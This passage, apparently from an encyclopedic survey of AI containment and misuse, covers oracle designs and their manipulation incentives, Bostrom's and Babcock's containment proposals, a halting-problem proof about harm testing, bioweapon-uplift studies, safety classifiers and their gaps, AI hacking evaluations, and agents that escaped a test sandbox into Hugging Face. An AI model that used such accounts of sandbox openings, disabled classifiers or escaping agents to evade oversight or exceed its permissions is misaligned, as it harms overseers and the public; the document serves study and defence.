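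Armstrong's follow-up paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe" but still strictly safer than general AIs, presumably because an AI free to act could also answer questions, so restricting it to answers removes dangers and adds none. That holds if everything else stays the same, but people might trust an oracle with questions that they would never let a free system act on. Armstrong also lists growing dependent on the oracle among the dangers.

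Another objection, recorded in the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, is that an oracle cannot be purely passive, because finding a correct answer means selecting it from many wrong ones, which is a kind of optimisation with correct belief as its goal. Such a search can be harmless, as when a chess program looks for good moves, but it can cause harm when the answer affects whether it turns out to be correct. Suppose a ministry asks whether a rival will mobilise its reserves within a month. The oracle answers yes, the ministry moves troops to the border, and the rival mobilises in response. The forecast was correct, so a system trained with rewards for accurate forecasts would be rewarded for helping to cause a crisis.

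In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and a co-author warn that most oracles would have reason to manipulate their users through their answers. They offer two designs to remove this incentive. In one, the "counterfactual" oracle, a random event sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and the system is scored only on those hidden answers, by automatic comparison with what later happened. Since nobody reads the answers that are scored, the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. The design suits questions whose answers can be checked later, and its forecasts describe a world in which nobody has seen them. In the mobilisation example, the ministry would learn what the rival was likely to do if left alone, but not how the rival would respond to the ministry's own reaction.

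The other design is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry at most 1,024 different messages (2^10), which leaves the oracle little room to persuade anyone. But a single "yes" can still do damage if someone has already decided how to act on it, such as an officer who has asked whether an attack is under way.

### Bostrom's division

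In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper, divided proposals for controlling a superintelligence into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection tries to give it goals it can safely pursue. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his four methods of each kind.

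There are four capability methods. Boxing restricts the machine's sensors and its means of acting, and stunting gives it inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous, and incentives make it depend on rewards that people control. Boxing corresponds closely to leaving out a network connection, and stunting to leaving out a dangerous skill. Unlike the other methods, incentives work only if the machine cares about the reward and trusts people to provide it, and Bostrom worried that it might not. Incentives would not count as containment under a definition that applies whatever the system's goals are.

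To shape a machine's motivation, developers could write ethical rules into it, train it to stay within modest limits, give it a procedure for working out better moral rules than their own, or extend a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain. Bostrom's best-known warning is about badly chosen goals. For example, a machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

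*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports a general view that capability control is at best a temporary measure against superintelligence. Yampolskiy thinks developers probably have to build in good motives from the start. He chooses to study the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. Few would apply that standard to a model that ranks targets for an officer. A barrier that stops most of that model's mistakes from reaching a weapon is worth having, even if it may fail in ten years.

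### What a container must do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treated containment as an engineering task with a limited purpose. Containment was meant to let developers test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most mental tasks, before anyone knew how it would behave. But the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

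They illustrate this with a system trained only to get high scores in a video game. It would learn to exploit bugs in the game as readily as it learned to jump, since both raise the score. If exploiting a bug in the computer running the game raised the score further, the system's goal would give it no reason to avoid doing so. The system could do this without malice, and the scenario has seemed more plausible since agents left their test environments in 2026.

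The 2016 paper sets six requirements for a container. It should block every input and output that the developers did not intend. It should keep logs and debugging information out of the system's control, so that programmers can see what the system really computed. It needs tripwires that the system cannot remove or study in detail. The same inputs should always produce the same behaviour, so that developers can reproduce and examine strange results. The hardware should return to a clean state after each test, and experiments running at the same time should be unable to communicate with each other.

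An air gap helps with only one of the six requirements, the one about inputs and outputs, and only partly meets it. It does not stop a system from falsifying its own test results or altering the machine it runs on. The authors thought an air gap was harder to maintain than people suppose, partly because staff may create their own connections when isolation interferes with their work. In 2016 they knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they believed developers could build it mostly from existing parts.

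In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) checked public records of security flaws and found that every major product they examined for isolating software had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They therefore recommended layering several different kinds of barrier, with detectors to warn developers when the system breaches one. They were concerned that a system could escape through people, networks or hardware, and no single product covers all three.

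It is harder to know who would tolerate confinement. Babcock and colleagues sort the measures by how much they burden the people developing the system.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a new software library | Firewalls, virtual machines and other software barriers |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Independent live supervision; specialised hardware; keeping the system from building up information about its researchers between runs |
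| Heavy | A severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers; running the system as an encrypted computation; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the day but probably not for a system that could improve itself. They expected laboratories in a race to refuse heavy measures, because any laboratory that adopted them would fall behind. The medium level is therefore the most important in practice, but it had received little study. Military users would have a similar problem in wartime, when commanders would want to remove slow or awkward safeguards first.

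The 2017 paper suggests withholding books on psychology, negotiation and computer security from the system, along with details of its container and the people who run it. But the system needs a great deal of information about people to learn what they value, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Developers have since trained language models on huge collections of public text, so a typical model starts out with much of the information the paper suggests withholding.

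The guidelines are less developed on the human side. Only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so they can be screened and trained. But they would be under great stress, and one of them might release the system out of conviction. They might also ignore or switch off a tripwire that kept giving false alarms.

Both papers cite the AI-box games as evidence that people are hard to secure. The 2016 paper infers that, past some level of intelligence, developers should not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations. The games are weak evidence for this precaution, though it may be wise. The 2017 paper more carefully calls the games informal studies, and notes that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or how people might open a container by accident.

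Babcock and his co-authors wanted to use containment as a tool for developing AI systems that would eventually not need it, because those systems would have learned human values and would help their makers correct faults. They did not expect containment to control a superintelligence permanently.

### A proof about testing for harm

Even if containment held during testing, developers would still have to decide whether the system was safe to release. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program could make that decision for them in every case. Their proof depends on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

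Some computer programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one method that can tell which will happen, for every program and every input. Turing showed that no such method exists. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program X and uses H to predict whether X halts when given its own text as input. If H predicts that X halts, D runs for ever; otherwise, D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H can't always be right.

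Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the problem of detecting harm to this one. Suppose somebody had a program called Harm that could examine any program together with its input, would always finish, and would correctly report whether running that program would harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program P that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I, in isolation, so that T itself can hurt nobody.
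2. Carry out some harmful action.

If T halts, P goes on to the second step and does harm. If T runs forever, P never gets there. So P is harmful exactly when T halts on I:

Harm(P) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Applying Harm to the text of P would reveal whether T halts on I, without running P. Since T could be any program and I any input, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

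The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. It assumes that a superintelligence could simulate any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could perform at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, a perfect controller would need a program that can always determine whether another program will cause harm, and no such program can exist.

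### How far the proof reaches

The proof is correct, but it is about the limits of testers and has very little to do with intelligence, since P can be a completely unintelligent program. The paper also mentions a more general result, Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For a similar reason, no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given word.

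The proof also does not rule out checking particular systems. Undecidability means that no single method works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about superintelligence, gives the example of a noughts and crosses program, which people can check completely from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal checking works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a practical judgement about how complicated such a machine would be, which the theorem does not establish.

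They illustrate the practical difficulty with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified the winners only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and about 40 five-state machines remained undecided. The example shows how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. But a problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, and in 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case.

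A time limit also changes the problem. If the container cuts P off after a million steps, a tester can find out whether P does harm in that time by simulating those steps. The tester no longer needs to know whether T would ever stop. Such a limit is natural for a model that ranks targets and then stops. It helps less with an agent that keeps reacting to messages from outside, since the tester would have to know those messages in advance or simulate a great many possibilities.

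The proof also does not rule out an overcautious controller. The paper concedes that approximate tests are possible, but concludes that even in the best case some small rate of error would remain. Those errors need not include approving a harmful program. A controller could spend a day looking for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse to run it if the search fails. As long as its rules are sound and its description of the world is accurate, it will never approve a harmful program. Like heavy containment, this approach gives up usefulness for safety, because the controller will reject some harmless programs, and the theorem implies that no refinement can eliminate all of those mistakes.

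Describing the world accurately is probably the harder part. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone could write perfectly reliable safety rules in a precise programming language. Nobody can do that for a model that gives advice, because nobody has an exact definition of which sentences will lead to harm, and the harm also depends on which officer reads them and when. A faster or cleverer checking program would have the same problem.

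Some barriers work without anyone having to predict what the machine will do. The proof assumes that the machine can perform at least one harmful action, and a designer can remove a particular action by leaving out the hardware for it. The paper notes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a chain of events that ends in the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people use their phones without worrying about it. It attributes this to practical confidence and expresses doubt that such confidence would extend to a superintelligence. But much of that confidence is justified because the launch procedure requires human crews, whatever the app does.

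## Weapon knowledge in text, and attempts to withhold it, 2023 to 2026

A model can contribute to harm without being involved in a launch procedure, by explaining to someone how to build a weapon. That person does the physical work, so an air gap around the model's computer makes no difference as long as they can read the screen. Developers can still restrict what the model knows and what it passes on.

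### From an answer to an act

When someone's first attempt fails, they can describe what happened or upload a photograph, and the model can suggest what went wrong. This troubleshooting is probably more useful than the original explanation, since libraries and search engines already offer plenty of explanations but rarely cover a person's particular failure.

The person still needs materials, equipment, money, time and a place to work unnoticed. They also need tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. How much a model helps depends on which of these is hardest to get. For a nuclear weapon, it is the fissile material, which text cannot supply. Expertise is a larger part of the barrier to a biological weapon.

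Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, focused its early tests and safeguards on biological weapons because of their possible consequences. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education develop such weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI on a similar precaution it took that year with its ChatGPT Agent.

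### A laboratory trial with novices

These precautions relied heavily on written tests, in which models had begun to outscore experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

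Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no instruction except safety training and four hours of training in using language models. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Together, the five tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

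Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

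Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

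For the three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Even at that upper limit, the completion rate would rise only from 6.6% to about 15%. Most novices would still fail, but that would not much reassure a government worried about thousands of people trying.

Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved choosing and assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

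These weaknesses lie partly in the models and partly in the people using them, and both can change quickly. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to beginners with four hours' training using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for advanced models. The trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether AI would help someone obtain one.

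### Anthropic's findings on its own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

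In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that restrict advanced biology, while vetted users can get the biological capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. In the accompanying system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

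Much of the evidence came from three exercises with people.

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a crop against an engineered disease | Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert | Three teams with plant-disease specialists, three with generalists; all had the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Planning with a new chemical agent | Seven chemists with doctorates and the model | Three chemists with only the internet | Anthropic reported significant uplift |
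| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled model user | None reported | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |

The crop exercise was the strongest sign of CB-2 capability. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Generalist teams took the top two places, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken both places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The estimated time saving is more impressive, though it rests on the graders' judgement because no team worked without the model.

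Mythos 5 also scored 0.56 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for good scores on the same test, but participants in their trial still finished few tasks. Anthropic's participants wrote plans, and the company could not check in a laboratory whether their biological designs would work. Its experts also found serious faults in the model, which rarely produced new ideas, made arithmetic errors, carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and gave invented figures as confidently as ones it had found in a source. Beginners would often miss errors that an expert might catch, which may help explain why AI looks more useful in Anthropic's exercises than in the novice trial.

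Later models have stayed in the same category. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

The CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording is more specific and so easier to test. But in August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models might give significant uplift to the people it worries about while remaining below the new threshold. It is hard to see how such models would have stayed below the old one. The change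 has mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic added the biology restrictions to Fable 5 anyway.

### How much outsiders have checked

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5 tests itself, though outsiders took part in several. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte probed the model and reached similar conclusions to the other expert reviewers. Independent specialists graded the plans from the exercises. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished biological data for two automated tests, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The evaluation organisation SecureBio helped design other automated tests.

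This is useful evidence about particular abilities, but an Anthropic officer, not an independent body, decides whether the model crossed a threshold. The Next Web reports that a trust with power over the company can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but has not done so. SecureBio lists several outside assessments of other companies' models before release, most recently of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

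Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that these included five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced biology that might help in developing weapons, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, some of these researchers had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, but the company was unsure what they were trying to do. One of them had asked for help with a grant application to fund experiments on a virus.

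Such cases cannot show how much the model helped or whether anyone intended to make a weapon. But these users were trained scientists, unlike the beginners in the Boston trial, so even a very precise measurement of novice uplift would not have revealed how much these scientists gained.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

One way to withhold weapon knowledge from a model is to keep it out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. These models are small by current standards, but training each one took 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

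To build their filter, they used an existing language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter discarded every match, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. A milder version passed the matches from the shorter final stage to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them as harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

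The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing a list of options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Their main advantage was their resistance to further training meant to restore the knowledge. They withstood 10,000 steps of it on about 300 million tokens of related biology, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps.

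O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, presumably because the models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. A model with a search tool could find such a passage itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text.

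The researchers reply that if a search tool can find a passage, a person can too, so the model adds little. This argument is fair when the person only needs to look up a fact. It is weaker for a more capable model, which could explain the passage, connect it with others and help when an experiment fails. Anthropic's reviewers praised Mythos 5 for this kind of synthesis across published work.

The test was also limited because it asked about harmless material as a stand-in for weapon knowledge, and some questions were easy to guess. On the original version, always choosing the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They did not test larger models, which might work out the missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

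### Classifiers

A classifier checks conversations as they happen, without changing what the model knows. It is usually a second AI system that labels what the user types, what the model produces, or both. When the classifier flags something, the developer can block the answer, send the question to a weaker model or have someone review the conversation.

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, began secretly testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish work on nuclear weapons from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic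 used the list to build a classifier, and announced in August 2025 that the classifier was already running on part of Claude's traffic.

Anthropic and the NNSA could not test the classifier together on real conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore generated test prompts from the NNSA's examples, more than 300 prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the expected answers.

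These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were about weapons, because all the errors were missed weapon prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapon prompts and 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If the set had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80 (0.99^80).

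In real traffic, by contrast, very few conversations are about building weapons. Suppose 10,000 people discuss nuclear topics and ten of them are seeking help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce nine or ten correct warnings and about 200 false ones, a problem that missile-warning systems share.

Anthropic found false warnings once the classifier was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was there. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and the published figures do not show how well the classifier detects carefully disguised questions.

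The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing, along with a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Serious harm is therefore unlikely, although the search could have missed something. Anthropic concluded that similar undetected gaps had become more likely.

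### What withholding costs researchers

The knowledge that might help someone make a pathogen also helps people make vaccines and protect crops. In Anthropic's crop exercise with Mythos 5, plans that might have taken months took two days. This result was the strongest evidence of the model's danger and also good evidence of its usefulness.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted topic in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at release. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up an alternative. Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that triggered the switch was sometimes comically broad.

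The answer from a weaker model makes these mistakes less harmful, and vetted researchers can apply for the full abilities. A well-known institute will presumably find vetting easier than a small laboratory. Vetting might not have stopped the researchers whose accounts Anthropic banned, since a capable scientist with a plausible grant application is hard to distinguish from other applicants.

Filtering also removes knowledge that some legitimate researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear loss in school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they were removing. Virologists are therefore most likely to be affected. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted researchers the missing material through a separate database. This would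 make use of a filtered model's ability to draw on supplied text, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. This lets outside researchers study the model and spreads control of the technology beyond a few companies. But whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifier, retrain the model and ignore the developer's terms of use. The developer can't monitor conversations with the copies or recall them. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a company that withholds an ability may delay its wider availability by about a year.

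Filtering suits these models better because the filtered knowledge is missing from every copy of the weights. The protection that O'Brien and colleagues measured is still modest in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 10,000 steps of further training could probably run more. They think obtaining good training material would be the bigger obstacle. The documents and questions in their research set cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and a set containing real weapon knowledge would need rarer expertise. The expense and expertise required would deter an individual much more than a state, which may already have the documents if it has its own weapons scientists.

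Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think that such states were making this a priority. A state that stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers on Anthropic's servers, and the model would still have any knowledge that the company had not filtered out in training.

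## Harm through software tools and networks, 2023 to 2026

Someone who learns about weapons from a model still has to do the physical work. A model with software tools can act without a person, but only on things that computers control. The physical harm it could do therefore depends on how well it can break into computers and what those computers are connected to.

### How text becomes action

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. A computer runs a model's command the same way it would run an engineer's. What the command can affect depends on the permissions of the account that runs it and on which other machines that account can reach.

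Seeing the results of its commands makes an agent much more capable than a chatbot. When a command fails, the model gets the error message and can try something else, and it can keep trying for days. But the returned text is also the only information the model has about the system it is acting on. A real company's server and a server in a realistic test can return identical text, and confusion between the two contributed to three break-ins in 2026.

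Developers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the commands can affect. Complete isolation would make many tasks impossible, so most sandboxes have openings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents could install extra software from an internal package store, even when their sandboxes had no internet access. The store was connected to the internet so that it could download the packages.

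### From a network to a machine

Programmable logic controllers run much industrial machinery. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes them as specialised computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves. The best-known attack on them is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2009. An intruder might reach a controller remotely if the controller connects to the internet, even indirectly through several other machines.

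| System | What a command over the network could change | What usually limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, water works or gas plant | Valves, pumps, motors and temperatures | A separate control network, mechanical safety devices, operators on site |
| Power grid | Breakers that connect or cut off lines | Automatic protection equipment, crews who can switch by hand |
| Hospital | Patient records, schedules and some medical devices | Staff who can work from paper, though more slowly |
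| Remotely operated laboratory | Which materials a machine mixes or heats | The materials already loaded, staff who fill and empty the machine |
| Robot or drone | Where it moves and what it picks up | Its range and strength, an emergency stop |
| Hand-operated valve or locked store of nuclear material | Nothing directly | A person has to act |

An intruder who breaks into a factory's office computers still has to find a route to the machines' controllers, which a careful operator keeps on a separate network. The intruder then needs to know what each setting does in that particular plant, since closing the same valve might burst a pipe in one factory and do nothing noticeable in another.

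Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) finds that the few attacks that reach machinery differ mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. At one food plant, an attacker changed the central controller's credentials and locked the operators out of managing it. Profero, the firm that handled the response, attributed the campaign to an Iranian state-directed group. In a separate case, an attacker wiped a controller's configuration. Neither attack required much understanding of the process, and each is more likely to stop production than to cause an explosion.

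A model may reduce this protection, because it can explain a controller's manual as readily as a biology paper. It would still have to learn how the particular plant behaves, and a failed experiment on running machinery may alert the operators. The separation between networks is also weakening. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) reports that office and control systems at nuclear facilities are increasingly interconnected, and notes that attackers who falsify sensor readings can evade conventional network monitoring.

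Hospitals are an exception because treatment depends on their office computers. An intruder could harm a patient by deleting a list of allergies, without tampering with a medical device.

Some developers are deliberately connecting agents to machines. In 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of scientific laboratories and manufacturers a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification for letting agents operate physical devices safely. An agent in such a laboratory would already have access to the devices, so safety would depend on the limits the laboratory sets on each one.

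### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its hardest tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers on four subnetworks. The AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

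Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model had finished in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two were equally good, the newer one would have had at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time.

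AISI also tests models on a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. The test is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the test in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI's blog has not announced any results on a simulated industrial system since.

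These results show that a model can carry out a long attack without human help when a route exists and nobody is defending the network. AISI's networks contain deliberate weaknesses, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real power company might have no usable route from its office to its controllers, or its staff might notice the intruder at the fifth step. However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a real attacker could afford many more.

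AISI's shorter tests also show rapid improvement. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

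AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An electricity company may therefore have only a few months to prepare for attackers who can use models as capable as today's best without a developer monitoring them.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, agrees that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attack on a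 fully hardened target. The two findings are compatible because many systems are well protected without being fully hardened. For weapons and power plants, the lack of a successful attack on a fully hardened target is probably the more important finding, provided that their operators have hardened them to that level.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It gained access to a few of them.

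Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The attackers had presented the work as legitimate security testing. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or labelled public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its detection methods.

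The estimate of the model's share of the work is based on Anthropic's own records. Even if it is too high, the campaign shows that a group can carry out more attacks with the same number of skilled people. The attackers aimed to steal information, so the case is not evidence about whether an agent could operate a chemical plant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The agents could run code and install packages, but OpenAI intended them to have no internet access and no contact with each other. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

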